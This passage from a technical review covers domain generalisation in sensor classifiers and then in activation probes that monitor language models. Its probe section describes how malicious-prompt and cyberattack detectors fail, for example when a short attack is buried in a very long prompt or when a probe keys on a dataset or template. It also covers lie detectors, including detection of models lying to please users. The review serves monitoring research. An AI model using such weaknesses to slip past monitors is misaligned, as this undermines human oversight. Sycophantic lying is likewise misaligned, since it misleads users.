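| Baseline | 55.4% | 49.4% | 47.5% | 49.0% |
| Winner | 64.1% | 58.3% | 47.5% | 56.2% |
| Fourth-placed team | 60.8% | 57.3% | 51.7% | 56.2% |

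Four of the five unknown devices were simulated, and the fifth was a real GoPro. The winner beat the baseline by 9 points on the simulated devices but did no better than the baseline on the GoPro. On the GoPro, 18 of the 31 entries did worse than the baseline, and the best scored 53.0%. The fourth-placed team did as well as the winner across the five unknown devices, so the winner's lead over that team came entirely from known devices.

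The winner may have done better on the simulated devices than on the GoPro because every simulated device is an altered version of device A, which also supplied most of the training clips. This is a likelier reason than the winner's imitation of microphones in training, because the eighth-placed team did not use that method and its better entry still scored 55.1% on the simulated devices and 44.7% on the GoPro. The GoPro may also be harder for any classifier. The contest results cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody trained a network on GoPro clips.

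Accuracy barely changed in new cities. The baseline scored 53.3% in cities from its training data and 53.0% in two new ones, and the winner was slightly more accurate in the new ones.

The contest shows that better training can greatly improve a network of fixed size. All the entries were small, so it cannot show how a large network would do on the same devices. More parameters did not guarantee a better result among the entries. One with 31,260 parameters scored 54.1% on unknown devices, and one with 126,858, stored at lower precision, scored 46.6%.

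The 2026 DCASE contest has no direct successor to this test. *Heterogeneous Audio Classification* replaced the scene task, which had run in all 11 earlier contests. In another 2026 task, a sound classifier must learn from several domains in sequence, without access to data from earlier domains.

### The same task at different sizes

Lu and colleagues tested this more directly by training networks of different sizes on the same muscle-signal data. Larger networks did better with ERM, but the largest was still less accurate than a small network trained with Fish. Size helped more with Mixup than with ERM, raising accuracy from 54.5% to 68.4%. With RSC, which stops a network from using the features it depends on most, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 73.6% as the network grew.

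Lu and colleagues suggest that larger networks benefit more from aggressive augmentation. They do not report in-distribution accuracy for these networks, so we cannot tell from their results whether the drop in accuracy out of distribution depends on network size.

Sazdar and colleagues pruned a network and measured its average accuracy on unfamiliar image environments. Accuracy was 65.7% for the full network, 65.9% with 40% of its weights removed, and 62.2% with 80% removed. The smallest network therefore kept about 95% of the full network's accuracy, less than the 98% given in the paper's summary. Removing 80% of the weights lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 46.4% on wildlife photographs but raised it slightly on PACS.

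This suggests that many of a trained network's weights are often unnecessary, but it does not show that a small network trained from scratch would do as well. Even the most heavily pruned of these networks has about 80 times as many weights as the DCASE baseline.

### Hand-designed features and deep networks

Before deep learning, engineers usually computed features from each signal, such as its average or main frequency, and gave them to a simple classifier. Deep networks learn their own features, which takes more parameters. Comparing the two approaches therefore tests more than the effect of size, but designers of small devices often have to choose between them.

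Bento, Rebelo and colleagues (2022) compared classifiers that use handcrafted features with convolutional networks on accelerometer recordings, in *Comparing Handcrafted Features and Deep Neural Representations for Domain Generalization*. They converted five public datasets to the same sampling rate and five activities (walking, running, sitting, standing and using stairs). For each five-second window they computed 192 features. A logistic regression on these features has 965 parameters, and a network with one hidden layer of 128 units has about 25,000. The convolutional networks received the signals themselves.

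The table gives F1 scores. The new-dataset tests leave the test dataset out of training entirely.

| Model | Random split | New people | New dataset, trained on four others | New dataset, trained on one other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 92.1% | 80.8% | 66.9% | 48.3% |
| Residual network | 92.5% | 81.2% | 67.2% | 46.6% |
| Convolutional network with added features | 93.5% | 85.3% | 67.7% | 47.8% |
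| Features, one hidden layer | 92.9% | 87.1% | 70.1% | 51.5% |
| Features, logistic regression | 90.5% | 87.1% | 71.9% | 51.0% |

Logistic regression came last on the random split, so an engineer choosing a model by that test would have rejected it, but it beat every deep network on the other three tests.

The features seem to explain logistic regression's success better than its small size does. The network with one hidden layer has 26 times as many parameters and did about as well on unfamiliar data. Among the deep networks, the simplest one (not in the table) had the lowest average on the three harder tests, 62.9%. The variety of the training data mattered even more than the features, since logistic regression scored 21 points higher after training on four other datasets than after training on one.

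In *Investigating Domain-agnostic Performance in Activity Recognition using Accelerometer Data*, Hasthanasombat, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) used a narrower task, telling walking from climbing stairs with a sensor on the right wrist. They trained on each of three datasets in turn and tested on all three. When the training and test datasets were the same, they tested on people held out of training. Their simple model computed the strength of the low frequencies in each window and fed these numbers to a small network.

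The simple model was more accurate on average than one of two established deep networks ($p = 0.0006$). The difference in accuracy between it and the other network could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.13$). The simple model also trained at least ten times faster. With only two activities and 26 people, the study is weak evidence about wearable sensors in general, but its results are consistent with the larger comparison.

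Results for industrial machines are less one-sided. Goodarzi, Schütze and Schneider (2025), in *Domain shifts in industrial condition monitoring*, compared a classical approach with four kinds of neural network on seven tasks, including detecting bearing faults from vibration and measuring naphthalene with a gas sensor. For the classical approach, they searched 70 combinations of feature extraction, feature selection and a simple classifier. They tried up to 100 settings for each kind of network. On random splits, every model was nearly perfect on five tasks. When they held out a whole operating condition or machine, only two tasks still had any model with near-perfect accuracy.

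According to the abstract, classical methods did better on four of the seven tasks, but the results section lists only three where they had the highest accuracy: two on a hydraulic system and one on damage to a carbon-fibre plate. They came a close second on three more, including the gas task. On the remaining task, estimating wear on a mechanical axis using data from other axes, every method did little better than guessing.

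The comparison may favour the classical methods, because the researchers limited each network's training to 60 seconds and their main comparison uses only the best of the 70 combinations for each task. On the hydraulic tasks, the worst combination was about 60 percentage points less accurate than the best, so an engineer who chose badly could get much lower accuracy than the main comparison shows.

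Still, 44% of the leading classical models used fewer than 20 features. The best model for the hydraulic valve used four, computed from a signal of 6,000 readings. Goodarzi and colleagues traced these features to the part of the signal where the valve switches, which is where an expert would look.

### Why knowledge of the sensor can beat capacity

A hand-designed feature can remove an effect of the environment that a network would have to learn to ignore. Suppose a classifier must tell standing still from the peak of a running stride, using a phone that measures acceleration along two axes. The total acceleration is 1 g at rest and 2 g at the peak, in the same direction. In one training environment the phone is upright, so the readings are (0, 1) and (0, 2). In the other it lies on its side, so they are (1, 0) and (2, 0). The magnitude of each reading is the same in both environments, so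 a classifier given only the magnitude does not have to learn to ignore the phone's orientation.

A network could learn to answer "running" whenever the larger reading exceeds 1.5. This rule is always right in both training environments. But if the phone is at 45 degrees, the peak of the stride reads (1.41, 1.41), and the rule misses it. An engineer who knows that turning the phone does not change the total acceleration would compute

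$$\sqrt{x^2+y^2},$$

which is 1 at rest and 2 at the peak, whatever the angle. One threshold on this feature then works in every position.

More data from the original two positions would not help the network, because both rules fit those positions perfectly, but data from a third position could rule out the wrong rule. Extra capacity can make the problem worse, since a more flexible network can learn more wrong rules. Hasthanasombat and colleagues give a similar reason for limiting the rules a model can learn. If walking data came only from elderly people and running data only from young ones, a flexible model could classify by age. They limited the rules to low frequencies because people repeat most movements no more than a couple of times a second.

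If this argument is right, hand-designed features should help most when there are few training environments. In the results of Bento and colleagues, however, logistic regression led the convolutional network by 5.0 points after training on four datasets but by only 2.7 after training on one. Features can remove only the effects that their designer anticipated, so one possible reason is that the features themselves vary between datasets, for example because people wore the sensors in different places.

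Hand-crafted features can also discard useful information. Using total acceleration, like training on random rotations, discards the angle, which may be all that distinguishes lying from standing. Bento and colleagues also point out that engineers may have to rewrite the feature calculations for each device, but can usually transfer a network's weights with little effort. A model with 965 parameters is therefore not necessarily the easiest to install.

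### Large pretrained models

Pretraining might provide some of the knowledge that engineers otherwise build in by hand, but a large model does not automatically have the right knowledge. Lu and colleagues used the HARGPT method to prompt a language model with 120 billion parameters to name activities from motion-sensor readings. The model was right 5.5% of the time on each of two groups of people, while guessing among the dataset's 12 activities would score about 8%. A small convolutional network trained on data from other people scored 67.1% and 64.8% on the same two groups.

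The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the small network had trained on labelled readings of the same activities from the same kind of sensor, while the language model answered without such training. The language model's below-chance score may also reflect a problem with the prompt or a tendency to name a few activities too often. Lu and colleagues describe these experiments as initial. They used OpenAI's GPT-OSS, a language model from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

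Training a large model on sensor signals is more promising. Lu and colleagues describe SensorLLM, which first teaches a language model to connect sensor signals with text and then trains it to recognise activities. They say it generalises well across datasets. Another system, CrossHAR, pretrains on unlabelled motion signals. They tested neither system in HAROOD, so there is no direct comparison with their small networks. The earlier result from TransfHAR is also encouraging, because its pretrained network needed very little labelled data from each new person.

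A device with 128 kB of memory cannot hold such a model, but a small network can learn from its outputs. Ten of the 12 teams in the DCASE contest used distillation, and most of their teachers were pretrained on AudioSet. But distillation was not essential. Schmid and colleagues note that the second-placed team relied on pruning instead, and its best entry scored 55.4% on unknown devices, less than a percentage point below the winner.

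### When the test data overlap with pretraining

In a test of domain generalisation, the test environment is supposed to be new to the model, but pretraining can break this assumption. Image benchmarks often hold out one style, such as sketches, from the final stage of training. But a model pretrained on images from the web has probably trained on many sketches already, and perhaps on some of the test images. Sazdar and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed that the apparent success of large pretrained models on these tasks is often an "illusion" due to such contamination.

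Even partial overlap between the pretraining data and the test set can hide most of a drop in accuracy. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on inputs like those in its pretraining data and 60% accurate on others. If 80% of the supposedly new test set resembles the pretraining data, the model scores 88%. The measured drop is only 7 points, although accuracy falls by 35 points on the inputs that really are new.

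Researchers can check whether overlap with the pretraining data raises a model's test accuracy by removing similar samples from that data and training again. Scoring the overlapping and non-overlapping test samples separately takes less compute. Both checks require access to the pretraining data, which companies seldom publish for their largest models. Test samples recorded after a model's release cannot be in its pretraining data, but the model may still have trained on the same kind of environment.

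Many sensor datasets are public, so they have this problem too. Lu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Haresamudram and colleagues which argues that large language models memorise sensor datasets. Memorisation would have raised the language model's score in HAROOD, so it cannot explain why the score was low.

The DCASE rules forbade both students and teachers to train on other recordings from the contest's own dataset. But a teacher trained on AudioSet could still have trained on sound from a GoPro, which the contest's training set lacked, because AudioSet's clips come from YouTube, where people upload videos from phones and action cameras. If so, it did not help the winner, whose accuracy on the GoPro recordings was the same as the baseline's.

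## Do classifiers that read a language model's activations fail in the same way?

Probes, which are small classifiers trained on the internal activations of a larger model, mostly fail in the same way. A probe that works well on one dataset often does much worse on another. Shortcut features, changed relations and underspecified training also affect probes. The remedies differ more because a language model can easily write new training data, but this helps only if the data covers the right kinds of text.

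### Activations in place of sensor readings

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation vector, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a vector as input, just as the gas classifier took 128 sensor features. Training the probe does not change the language model.

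The simplest probe is a logistic regression. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the form

$$p(y=1\mid h) = \sigma\big(w\cdot(h-\mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $h$ is the activation vector of the text's last token and $\mu$ is the average of $h$ over the training set. On Llama-3.1-8B this probe has 4,096 weights, fewer than the gas network. Researchers call $w$ a direction, because the score depends only on how far $h$ lies along it. If the label is whether a statement is true, $w$ is a truth direction. The environment here is a labelled dataset, such as a set of statements about cities or a collection of exam essays.

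Most studies report AUROC, the same ranking score as the AUC in the breath tests. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it can stay high when accuracy falls. In the one-sensor example, an offset of +2 cuts accuracy almost to guessing but leaves AUROC at 0.998, because the order of the readings stays the same. A low AUROC is more serious than a low accuracy because moving the threshold cannot fix it.

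### Holding out whole datasets

Random splits are as misleading for probes as they were for gas sensors. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Some were malicious, such as requests for harmful content or instructions hidden in an email for an AI agent to follow, and the rest were ordinary questions and messages. A logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's activations had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, but only 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

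On the six datasets that came with their own test sets, the drop in accuracy ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points, a variation that the average doesn't show. The AUC of 0.912 is also hard to interpret, because it pools scores from 17 probes, one for each held-out dataset (Fomin merged two of the datasets). If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even if both rank their own prompts well.

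Eleven of the 17 datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so a probe could get the label right by recognising the dataset. This would have been easy, since a second classifier identified the dataset from the same activations with 89.1% accuracy. The gas recordings had a similar flaw, because each gas was recorded in its own period. But recognising the dataset can't explain the whole gap, which was 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both classes.

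Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting, class balancing and adversarial training. They changed the overall result by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, which raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34.4 on another. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify an attack, so removing it also loses information about attacks.

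Probes for language proficiency lost even more of their advantage. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained five kinds of probe on seven language models to predict language learners' levels, from beginner to advanced, from their essays. The 6,049 essays came from nine collections in seven languages. They scored the probes with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises each error by the square of the number of levels it is off by.

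| Classifier | New essays, same collections | Held-out collection |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Three surface features | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The surface features were essay length, average sentence length and average word length. The probes beat this baseline by 0.141 on familiar collections but by only 0.043 on unfamiliar ones, so most of the advantage they gained from the activations did not transfer.

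One possible reason for the fall is that the collections had different label frequencies. Almost all the Italian essays were at levels A2 and B1, while three quarters of the essays in one English collection were at B2 or above. A probe can therefore predict the level partly by recognising the language or the essay topic. The same essay could also have received different labels in different collections, because one collection averaged the judgements of three raters and another used the level of the learner's course. A probe can match both labels only if it also identifies the collection. Part of the fall may come from the score, because a probe can raise its kappa on pooled essays by telling high-level collections from low-level ones, which is impossible within a single collection.

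### From short prompts to long ones

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure with a much clearer cause. The team at Google DeepMind trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, but users can also send whole code repositories. The researchers made long test prompts by surrounding short requests with code, and the harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

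A standard linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose an attack consists of 100 tokens that each score +5, and every other token scores −1. The average is +2 in a prompt of 200 tokens, so the probe flags the attack, but it is almost exactly −1 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, so the probe misses it. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight, but a million ordinary tokens can still outweigh the attack.

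The design that the team chose calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest:

$$f = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. In the example the result is +5, however long the prompt is.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
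|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens, one version | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The last row shows the risk of using the maximum token score. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score by chance, 59% of 900,000-token prompts will contain at least one such token, compared with almost no 200-token prompts. Averaging over a window smooths out many of these isolated peaks.

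Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but Kramár and colleagues found that it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The window is designed around the fact that one malicious passage makes the whole prompt malicious. Like the hand-designed feature for total acceleration, it removes only the effect its designers anticipated. The same probe missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation, even though the training data included such conversations.

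Underspecification was a problem for these probes too. The team trained 100 copies of each probe with different random seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. Another copy often did much better on the test data, but the team could not have identified it from the validation data.

### One truth direction or several

Researchers disagree about whether language models represent truth in one general way that a probe could find. The best evidence that models do comes from transfer between topics. *The Geometry of Truth*, by Marks and Tegmark, describes probes trained on statements about which country a city is in and on their negations. For two Llama-2 models, these probes were 96% and 99% accurate on negated statements about Spanish translations. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier that used only the wording of the same statements scored 50%, so the probes must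 have used something other than the wording.

The negated training examples matter because truth probes can fail on negations. Levinstein and Herrmann found this in earlier probes, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites their result as a reason to judge probes by how well they transfer. Poulis and colleagues traced the failure through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements with "not". From layer 4 onwards, AUROC on new statements without "not" was nearly perfect. But between layers 4 and 10, AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0, which means the probes ranked false negated statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes ranked statements correctly with or without "not".

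The activations contain one direction that tracks whether a statement is true, and another that does so for plain statements but reverses for negated ones. If the training set has no negations, the two directions always agree, just as the two identical sensors did in the first room. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general one for about 10%, but the general one dominated in later layers. An engineer who chose a layer by in-distribution AUROC would have had no reason to avoid the early ones.

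Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer more broadly, using the activations of Llama-3.3-70B on true and false statements from five domains: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They added two datasets of lies. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as a lie.

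Within each domain, AUROC was above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five domains also worked on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two datasets of lies. A probe trained on the pretended dishonesty scored about 0.28 on the five domains. A score below 0.5 makes sense because the labels in that dataset reverse literal truth. A probe that learned only literal truth from those labels would rank statements in the five domains backwards and score 0.

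One probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them. This is possible only because the activations also reflect the instruction and its interaction with the truth of the statement. If the instruction and the truth had separate effects that added up, no linear probe could reverse its answer when the instruction changed. The context therefore helps the probe, as a thermometer on the device could help a gas classifier.

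This result is weaker evidence of generalisation than it may seem, because the joint probe had training data from every domain in the test. It shows that one rule can fit all these domains, meaning that $\lambda$ is small in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, but not that training would find a rule that also fits a domain missing from the training data. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may escape even a broadly trained detector.

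They also weaken one argument for separate truth directions. Earlier researchers had found that truth probes from different tasks were nearly at right angles, which suggested that they had learned different things. But two such probes can still agree if the activations vary mostly along one axis. Suppose the weights are (1, 1) for one probe and (1, −1) for the other, and the two features are uncorrelated with variances of 25 and 1. The ordinary cosine similarity is 0. If $\Sigma$ is the table of variances and covariances in the test data, the weighted version is

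$$\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma w_A}\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma w_B}} = \frac{25-1}{25+1} = 0.92.$$

The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary similarity. Using it to predict a failure requires labels from the new domain, though, because $w_B$ comes from a probe trained on that domain.

Models also have directions that work in only one domain. After Ying and colleagues removed the directions that worked in every domain, they could still train accurate probes within each domain, but these probes performed close to chance in the other domains. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested probes for correct answers on 11 language models. Probes trained on one dataset had an AUC of 0.39 to 0.66 on other datasets. Training on several datasets raised the AUC to between 0.73 and 0.91 on instruction-tuned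 models with at least a billion parameters. So a probe trained on one dataset can miss a general direction even when one exists.

The general direction seems easier to find for some concepts. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, trained probes on one type of grammatical error and tested them on others. Probes for Llama-3.1-8B beat probes with shuffled labels by at least 5 points in 94% of tests, but probes for a model with 14 million parameters did so in only 8%. Across all 25 models, accuracy was still 6.6 points higher on the type of error used in training.

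### Training data that breaks the shortcut

Many truth probes seem to miss the general direction because another feature predicts the label in their training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) suspected that existing probes were detecting whether an answer followed instructions. They asked questions such as "What is 7+6?" and required the answer in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. On Llama-3.3-70B, all but one of the existing probes had an AUROC below 0.4. The exception scored 0.956, but it ranked answers in the wrong order in another test.

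The team then trained a probe on simple facts, including examples where the prompt demanded a wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on the bracket test, but the researchers had designed the training data with this shortcut in mind. The more informative test used answers by role-played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The new probe scored 0.976 on that test, and the best earlier probe scored 0.901.

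Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, used a more general method. They wrote "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained the probe to detect whether that word was right. Each answer appears equally often with the right word and the wrong one, so its length or style alone cannot predict the label. On the model Gemma-2-2b, this lowered AUROC from 0.769 to 0.759 on the training dataset, but raised it from 0.654 to 0.745 on one new dataset and from 0.541 to 0.653 on another. It helped in five of six such transfers across three models. This probe and the one it was compared with took their activations from different tokens, so the change in labels may not explain all of the gain.

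These probes were small neural networks with about 600,000 weights, and they usually transferred better than linear ones. In Fomin's test on Llama-3.1-8B, however, logistic regression transferred better, with an AUC of 0.912 compared with 0.841 for a neural network. As with sensors, a larger classifier is not reliably better or worse in a new environment.

A transfer test can itself contain a shortcut. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUC of 1.000 in all six tests in which a lie-detection probe was trained on one subject, such as geography, and tested on another, such as science. But the same prompt template produced the lies for every subject, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

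### What a learned representation and cheap data change

Unlike an ageing gas sensor's readings, a language model's activations do not drift while its weights stay fixed, but an update can change them all at once. Ying and colleagues compared versions of Llama-70B before and after the training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on true and false statements detected lies told to please a user with an AUROC of 0.74 before this training and 0.62 after it, even though the researchers trained new probes for each version. Results also differ between models, so good transfer on one model is weak evidence of good transfer on another. For example, Fomin's probes detected 98.9% of the attacks in one held-out dataset on Llama-3.1-8B, but none on Qwen-3.5-2B.

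New training data is much easier to get for probes than for sensors. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026), four language models wrote labelled conversations for three tasks: detecting high-stakes situations, detecting harmful replies, and detecting whether a reply followed the user's instruction. There were four to six kinds of conversation for each task. When trained on the same kind of conversation it was tested on, a probe typically needed only 7 to 11 samples to make half of its possible gain. The tasks differed in how well a probe trained on one kind worked on the others.

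| Task | AUROC on other kinds, generated text | AUROC on other kinds, real text |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Cutting the training set from 590 samples to 80 therefore lowered AUROC by only a few hundredths on the first two tasks, but by up to 0.21 on the third, where the training set must include examples of each kind. Varied training data helps here, as it did with sensors, but how much depends on the task.

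Engineers still need to know the new environment when language models generate the training data. When the models had only a definition of the task and one example, probes for following instructions reached an average AUROC of 0.71 with 590 samples, compared with 0.98 for probes trained on the test distributions themselves. Checkervarty recommends measuring transfer between kinds on generated text before a monitor goes into use. Generated text gave the same order of difficulty as real text but higher scores throughout, so it is more useful for identifying which tasks need more variety than for predicting how accurate the monitor will be.
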